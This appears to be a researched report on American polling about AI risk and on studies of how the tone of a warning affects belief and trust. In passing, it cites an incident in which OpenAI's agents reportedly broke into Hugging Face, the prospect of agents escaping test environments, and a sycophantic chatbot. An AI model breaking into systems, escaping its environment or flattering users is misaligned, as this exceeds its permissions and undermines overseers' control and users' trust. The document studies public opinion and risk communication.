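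*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24 to 28 September. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a similar figure of 63% for February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May.

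The February figure may effectively have been the higher one. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", whereas almost everybody in the later poll chose one of the three speeds. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75% (63 ÷ 84). Differences between pollsters could explain that gap, so it is not evidence that the share fell, but there is no sign that it rose.

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, which is no real change. So the warnings don't seem to have made Americans' general view of AI more negative, perhaps because it was already negative. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI had risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% by June. Most of the rise among people over 30 came before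 the end of 2023.

It is harder to tell whether the warnings changed beliefs about extinction. In early June, 27% called it "likely", and in October, 33% saw a "high risk", but these were answers to different questions, and the October sample included adults who aren't registered to vote. The difference in wording could easily account for the six-point gap. Jain's ranking dates from three months before the warnings, so the same question would have to be asked again to show whether AI has become more important to the public. AI became prominent in several election campaigns that autumn, but largely because of data centres, which about two-thirds of Americans didn't want built.

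### Pause, slow down or carry on

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. Among the reasons against development, respondents rated extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power highest.

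Support for stopping shrinks when polls offer more alternatives. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 48% supported a pause, 31% supported continuing and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options the same month, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

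These results are compatible, because someone who would like AI to slow down will probably accept a pause if the only alternative is full speed, but choose a slower pace if that is an option. Campaigners can truthfully say that more people favour a pause than oppose one. However, all three questions about stopping were conditional or left the length of the pause open, so none measures support for a permanent ban of the kind Roman Yampolskiy wants.

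Pollsters have asked much less often whether people *could* control a superintelligence. The eight in ten who want the government to keep AI under human control may or may not think that is achievable. Quinnipiac came closer by asking which danger concerned people more. About 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% who worry about survival therefore include many who are more concerned about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

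Pollsters have also rarely asked directly whether the warnings are exaggerated, even though President Trump has called them a "hoax". Quinnipiac found that 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all about AI, but this is a poor measure of how many people think the warnings are exaggerated, because someone can be concerned about AI and still think that Coxon overstated the danger.

### What the experts expect and what they mind

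In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts are calmer about AI than the public by giving the same questions to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. They wrote 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person saw a random 15 and rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall.

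The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when they judged whether a scenario was good or bad. An expert would therefore tend to view an AI that decides court cases more favorably than a member of the public who saw the same risks and benefits in it. Legal and political decisions were among the subjects on which the groups differed most, while they agreed more closely about medical diagnosis and the criminal use of AI.

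So the public expects less of AI than experts do, and dislikes more of what it expects. Better information might change the public's expectations, but not necessarily its dislike, which depends partly on values. For example, proof that a machine can sentence defendants will not remove a lawyer's objection to letting it do so.

Most of the 71 scenarios are not about extinction, and the public is sometimes less alarmed than experts about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, the public thought a serious AI disaster by 2050 was less likely than experts did. In YouGov's March poll, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, almost the same as the 41% of all adults.

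Using AI doesn't reliably make people less worried about it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may differ in other ways, such as following AI news more closely, so their use of the tools may not have caused their concern. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear AI only because they are unfamiliar with it.

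### Whom people trust

Distrust extends to AI scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared American adults' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a random panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025. Respondents rated AI scientists worst overall when asked whether each group was credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct its mistakes, and beneficial to society.

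Most of the difference came from one part of the prudence score, the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. The researchers also checked whether people were merely uneasy about something new, according to *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary of its own study. If novelty were the reason, opinions should have improved as AI became more ordinary, but they didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025.

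A more recent survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), found the same worry alongside a good deal of hope. 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. At least a fifth must have expected both, since the two figures add up to 121%. More people also thought this use of AI would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%).

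This worry resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that developers can't choose what they are making, but it is much broader. People who say AI has unintended consequences may be thinking of lost jobs, lonely teenagers or bad medical advice from a chatbot. The Annenberg result also doesn't cleanly measure trust in independent researchers, because people asked about "AI scientists" may picture a professor or an OpenAI employee.

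Public trust in the companies is low. Only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 45% had none. In a poll by Gallup and Bentley University, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Many people therefore share a fear that these executives have expressed, without trusting the executives. These views are consistent, because someone who thinks a company is reckless has more reason to fear what it builds.

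Politicians don't benefit from this distrust. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. Yet people want AI regulated. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. Even among the few who felt very positive about AI, 43% said too little.

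An older study helps explain why people might want regulation from a government they don't trust. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. When people trust neither, the two effects work against each other. Support for rules remains high, so distrust of the companies may currently have the larger effect, though a correlation from 2023 can't establish that.

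The design of the rules may matter too. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were against. People can support such standards without trusting the companies or a particular party, though they would still have to trust whoever appoints the independent experts.

### Party and country

In a study published in June 2025, Walter and colleagues found that political ideology predicted people's opinions of AI scientists much less well than their opinions of climate scientists. Walter said AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

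YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June 2026) | 56% | 49% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, late May 2026) | 71% | 66% |
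| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI (ABC News, October 2026) | 40% | 24% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026) | 77% | 53% |

The two rows about speed show an apparent sudden split over the summer, though part of the change may come from methods, since different pollsters asked the two questions. Politicians did give voters reason to divide. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, while Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead. Republicans are also generally warier of regulation, and the gap on the regulation question was already wide early in the year.

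The left and right still agree on some points. In Politico's poll, 17% of voters on each side of the 2024 election said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Large majorities of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. They may disagree about how to do this, since 58% of voters on the left and 44% on the right supported a pause.

Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern it calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). People in poorer countries may see more to gain from a cheap AI tutor or doctor, while people in richer ones may see more to lose. Gallup's result can't show whether Americans are unusual in fearing extinction from AI, because general unease about AI is a poor guide to what either group thinks about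 that risk.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool and 27% use one every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on a job, a loan, college admission, parole or a patient's priority for treatment.

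## How the tone of a warning affects trust

Hardly anyone can check for themselves whether people could control a superintelligence, so most listeners judge a warning partly by who gives it and how it sounds. Tone has several parts, and a speaker can change them one at a time, as an engineer could when warning a town that the dam above it is unsafe.

| Part of the tone | One way to say it | Another way |
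|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The dam may fail | The dam will fail |
| Stated probability | There is a serious chance of failure this winter | There is a one-in-ten chance of failure this winter |
| Vividness | Water would flood the lower town | Water would reach the upstairs windows of the primary school |
| Emotional register | Residents should review their plans | I am terrified for my neighbours |
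| Remedy | (None) | Lowering the reservoir by three metres would make it safe |

The engineer needs residents to notice the warning, believe it, act on it, and trust her afterwards in case she has to warn them again. She may get some of these results without the others. One resident might believe her but stay because he has nowhere to go, while another might leave but decide that the engineer is hysterical. *Best practices for risk communication*, a forum post on academic research, lists institutional credibility and behaviour change as separate aims. Most experiments on warnings measure belief or intentions, and few measure trust in the speaker.

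### Fear and something to do about it

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to change belief or behaviour by describing a threat. The largest review, Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015), combined 248 samples with 27,372 people in total, mostly from studies of health. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations relative to comparison groups (d = 0.29). With a difference of that size, a random person who saw the frightening message will be more persuaded than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time.

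Fear appeals that also told people how to deal with the threat had about twice the effect (0.43) of those that didn't (0.21). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired on average. Peters, Ruiter and Kok were less encouraging in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They covered only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured behaviour, and found that a bigger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something about it.

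A health campaign can give a smoker a phone number to call for help quitting, but Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he couldn't do anything to control AI, has no equivalent step to take. Campaigners can offer him a petition, but its success depends on legislators and companies he may not trust. Fear may therefore achieve less in warnings about AI than the results from health campaigns suggest.

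Climate change is a closer comparison. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Feinberg and Willer gave students one of two articles about global warming that began with the same facts but ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Among students who strongly believed that the world is just, the dire ending increased doubt that global warming was real. The experiment had 97 participants and a second one had 45, which are small samples for a study that people often cite as proof that doom-laden messages backfire. The two endings also differed in whether they offered a remedy, so the gloom may not have caused the doubt.

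A much larger test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), by Vlasceanu and colleagues, compared 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages meant to provoke negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by about 12 percentage points. But none of the 11 persuaded people to put more effort into a task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it. So fear can increase attention without increasing action. The effect on sharing may not be general, because *When Fear Backfires* reports that emotional wording made people share threatening messages less.

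Vivid warnings also have mixed effects. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test of personalised letters about climate change, some supposedly from the reader's future child. The letters stirred emotions but didn't get people to do more. Letters that described both a good and a bad future may have made the good one seem less achievable.

In *Wages of Fear* (2018), the political theorist Alison McQueen argues that frightening messages about climate change can be defended against the usual criticisms, and that people who prefer hopeful messages haven't faced the dangers of hope. None of this climate research shows whether people who hear a frightening message trust the speaker less.

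### Admitting doubt

Research on uncertainty has measured trust more often. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants read a figure such as the unemployment rate by itself, while others also read that it was uncertain. Giving a numerical range hardly reduced trust in the figure or its source. Saying in words that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust somewhat more, but still not much.

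In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe and colleagues tested how a representative sample of Americans responded to predictions of sea-level rise. People trusted the scientists more when the prediction included both a best and a worst case, but not when it included only a worst case. The benefit of giving both cases disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects.

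Estimates of AI risk resemble that last version. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is given as a range, but no data establish either end. Admitting this is honest, but the experiments don't show that listeners will trust a speaker more for doing so.

Listeners may also take a probability differently than the speaker intends. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that people outside the labs increasingly hear a one-in-ten estimate as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. It compares the estimate to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

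A warning can reassure people if the risk it gives is lower than they expected. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace describes informal polls in which Americans estimated the risk from AI, read an argument that it was dangerous, and estimated again. Of the eleven arguments, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising the estimates, even though campaigners rely on it heavily. A reader of the post noticed a likely reason. The argument put experts' probability of extinction at about 5%, while participants had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24% for extinction or substantial disempowerment, so many of them learned that experts were less worried than they were.

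### When nothing happens

A warning can also reduce trust later if the danger doesn't arrive. The best evidence comes from weather forecasts, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

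Later research casts doubt on the explanation that people had stopped listening. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people there took shelter, and people had little idea what the rate was. Ripberger and colleagues measured trust directly in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015). People trusted the weather service less if they thought it gave many false alarms, but also if they thought it missed many tornadoes, so forecasters can't protect their reputation just by issuing fewer warnings.

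Stating a probability may help people trust a warning. LeClerc and Joslyn, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. The volunteers followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast stated the probability of frost.

A warning can also look false because people heeded it. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 they might subtract 65 from 0 and calculate that somebody born in 1965 was −65 years old. Engineers warned that this flaw, known as the Y2K problem, could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

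The quiet New Year was weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose somebody had put the chance that the fault would cause widespread failures if nobody repaired it at 50%. Suppose also that repairs would prevent those failures 95% of the time. After repairs, a quiet New Year is almost as likely if the danger was real (95%) as if it wasn't (100%), so the estimate should fall only from 50% to 49%. Without repairs, a real danger might have had only a 5% chance of passing quietly. A quiet New Year would then lower the estimate to about 5%.

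Places that did little Y2K repair work therefore provide better evidence. Sceptics point out that Italy spent much less than Britain or the United States and had few problems. Defenders reply that Italy relied less on old computers and got many repairs anyway, because software companies sold the same corrected products everywhere. The fault was real, and in Sheffield a hospital computer without a proper fix miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, who were then told the wrong risk of their babies having Down's syndrome.

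If governments slow AI development and no catastrophe follows, it may be impossible to tell whether the slowdown prevented one, because there will be no world without the slowdown to compare. Even an unheeded warning can be hard to judge. If the chance of extinction within a decade really is 10%, as Evan Hubinger roughly estimates, there is a 90% chance that the decade will pass without extinction and he will look like an alarmist. Since nobody would survive to confirm a correct warning of extinction, a speaker can build a track record only on nearer predictions, such as whether AI agents will break out of test environments.

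### Testing warnings about AI

The closest test of how a frightening tone affects trust in AI warnings is an experiment by Johanna, an Oxford master's student, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers rating the risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which weakened its effect somewhat.

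All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which fits the general finding about remedies. The frightening article raised support the most for a six-month pause in AI development.

Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, and the hopeful article also differed in content, because it told readers what people were doing about the problem. An equally frightening article that offered a remedy might have kept its credibility.

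Other experiments changed the content of a warning. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a chemical weapon. Stories about one identifiable victim raised concern more than stories that gave statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only invented one, described the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Extinction is harder to convey this way, because a story about one victim leaves out most of what makes it terrible.

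In Grace's polls, the arguments raised people's estimates by an average of only about 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. An early version listed unanswered counterarguments beneath each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them (21 against 7). Answering the counterarguments may avoid this effect. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion experiments found that a speaker who raises an objection and then answers it is both more credible and more persuasive than one who ignores it.

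One of Grace's eleven arguments was a decoy claiming that AI might threaten humanity by contributing a great deal to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. People's ratings of how compelling they find a message are evidently a poor measure of how it affects them.

In the most cited test of AI messages, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages each, drawn at random from 18, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. The messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

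Trippenbach and colleagues work for a campaign agency and two organisations that want stronger action on AI. They accept that extinction is a real risk, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look weak. But they go too far in concluding that such warnings are ineffective. Participants had to reject something each time, so one theme would have finished last even if all six had moved people to act. The test also compared themes rather than tones, so it doesn't show whether a calm message about extinction would do better than a hysterical one.

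Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers that they can't connect with their own lives. The first is doubtful. A well-known theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs, but in *Many Labs 4* (2022), 21 laboratories failed to reproduce one of its classic experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that the public searched eagerly for news about a teenager who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot, a story that is also about death but that a parent can easily imagine.

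A real event can make a distant danger easier to imagine. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script replaced the three men with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident.

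Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. In August the speaker also admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction, which may have helped. Even so, the result fits Grace's polls, in which expert opinion did worst. Listeners have to take Altman's fear on trust, whereas they can evaluate a break-in themselves.

Blunt warnings can also work in person, at least on people who choose to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from 89 people who heard Nate Soares speak at Harvard in March 2026. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with a physicist and took questions. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from wide ranges and most didn't change their answer. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who knew only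 a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

Soares co-wrote the report on his own event, and there was no comparison group. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results, perhaps including some who disliked the talk and left. Respondents may also have felt obliged to give a higher number after listening for an hour.

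Field randomly assigned the AI experts in his survey to read one of four texts: a sober explanation by Stuart Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future account by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Participants liked Russell's best. One participant complained that a reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." None of the texts clearly changed anybody's beliefs.

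The test was too small for that to mean much. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups requires about 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)² people in each group. The average fear appeal has an effect of d = 0.29, which would require about 186 people per group. With 22 per group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 or more. Field also asked people's views before the reading, which makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but it could still easily miss an effect of ordinary size.

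| Test | What the researchers compared | Closest measure to trust in the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna | Frightening, hopeful and mixed articles | How credible the article seemed |
| Ward and colleagues | One victim or statistics | None reported |
| AI Impacts | Eleven arguments | How compelling the argument seemed |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six subjects | None reported |
| Engagious | Company leaders' fears or a real incident | Whether listeners were convinced |
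| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The same people before and after a talk | None (it measured confidence in their own estimates) |
| Field | Four texts | Whether the text seemed convincing |

None of these tests measured trust in the person giving the warning. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines about existential risk measured concern about different harms. Studies with both "warning" and "trust" in their summaries usually concern trust in the AI system. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), for example, a banner saying that a chatbot tended to flatter its users reduced their trust in it slightly (d between −0.11 and −0.18) but had little effect on whether its advice swayed them.

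There is a little evidence on which channels people trust. *Paper Summary*, a post about an early test of media reports on AI extinction risk, reports that Americans and Dutch people generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. Campaigners have nevertheless turned to online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes people who normally make videos about romance novels or tech tips getting advice in Berkeley on how to warn their followers about rogue AI. Those followers may trust them more than they trust YouTube in general, just as people often trust a friend who works for an organisation they dislike. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, Ben, a charity communications specialist, could find nobody training doctors, clergy and other trusted people to talk about AI risk, as the British charity Climate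 Outreach does for climate change.

### Blunt or measured

People who think AI could kill everyone disagree about how to say so. Soares, writing shortly before his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky came out, argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners treat the belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. He recalls a dinner where other guests cautiously told an elected official that AI might someday help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

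Soares's best argument is that a softened warning looks suspicious. California's SB 1047 began as a response to catastrophic risk, but in his account it ended up requiring little more than annual safety reports. Soares thinks politicians noticed the mismatch between a warning that everyone might die and a request for paperwork, and concluded that the bill's real purpose was regulatory capture. Someone who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it might have passed if it had been a little milder. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

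He cites the early praise for his book as better evidence. Of about seven national security professionals he approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. That is an impressive response, but a book's endorsers are not a random sample. Most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public.

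The British campaign group ControlAI has tried the blunt approach on a larger scale. García Martínez describes the first six months or so of its meetings with British parliamentarians in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Andrea reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that by the end of 2025 the group had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians, and more than 110 lawmakers had recognised superintelligence as a national security threat. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* adds that 11 MPs sponsored an amendment on catastrophic AI risk, which the House of Commons had not yet considered. Some politicians will therefore publicly support action on AI risk after hearing plain talk about extinction. The results don't show whether bluntness worked better than a milder briefing would have, because nobody gave one to similar lawmakers.

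In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues for measured wording. He thinks some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that reminded people of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without enough evidence. He says this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks. He wants people to discuss the risks soberly, admit that they may be wrong, and ask for limited rules until the evidence justifies stronger ones.

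Amodei presents no data showing that alarming language caused the backlash. Politicians had other reasons to lose interest in AI risk, including competition with China, lobbying and the money AI was bringing in. His own measured essay also drew suspicion. Quartz described him as speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital." In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complained that Amodei was trying to look reasonable by putting down people who speak too plainly.

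After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that almost every version of AI companies' message sounds suspicious. If they say today's AI will transform people's lives, many people see little sign of it in their own experience. If they say future AI will be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. Changing the tone can't fix this, because the suspicion comes from the gap between what the companies say and what they do.

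Coxon's warning attracted far more attention than earlier ones. Axios notes that Amodei and others had been giving its reporters similar warnings for years, but that the tone and timing of this one provoked a strong reaction. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". But Coxon had also just quit his job, and Washington was already worried about the Hugging Face break-in, so his tone can't fully explain the attention.

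The strongest reason to expect that softening a warning will reduce trust is that people may find out. Leahy and Gabe, who both campaign against the race to build superintelligence, say they often meet people who think AI development should stop but publicly ask for something milder, because they believe a stop is politically impossible and want to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe criticised this as a kind of lying, and *On Lies and Liars* recounts that some readers replied that leaving something out is not a lie. That may be correct as a definition, but a senator who learned that an adviser had recommended a reporting requirement while privately expecting extinction would probably still trust the adviser less. Coxon accused AI executives of much the same thing.

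When alarmed experts soften their warnings, listeners find it harder to recognise the experts who are sincerely moderate. If an expert who puts the risk at 50% and one who puts it at 1% both say that the risks "deserve attention", a listener can't tell them apart. Once listeners suspect softening, they have to guess how much more worried each expert really is, and the one who meant 1% can no longer reassure them. Exaggeration causes a similar problem, because listeners who suspect it also discount sincere alarm.

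Soares says that by cowardice he means the content of a message, not its tone or demeanour, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. Amodei doesn't think catastrophe is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. When he says that the odds are good if people act carefully, he may be stating his belief as plainly as Soares states his. Much of the dispute over tone is therefore about how large the risk is. A speaker can follow both men's advice by calmly giving an honest estimate of the risk and explaining what would change that estimate and what should be done.

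Blunt wording can also misstate a belief. A reader who takes the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally may feel as misled as the senator after learning that the book's claim covers only something like present techniques.

An experiment could test whether sounding certain makes people trust a warning less. Two groups would hear the same facts from the same named scientist, but she would tell one group that superintelligence will cause extinction and the other that she puts the chance at 25%. Half of each group would also hear a specific remedy. The researchers would then ask whether people believed her, what they intended to do, and whether they would trust her on another subject. They would need about 400 people in each group to detect a fairly small difference (d = 0.2). They should ask the same people again a year later, because people might believe a confident warning at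 first and lose trust in the scientist only after nothing has happened.
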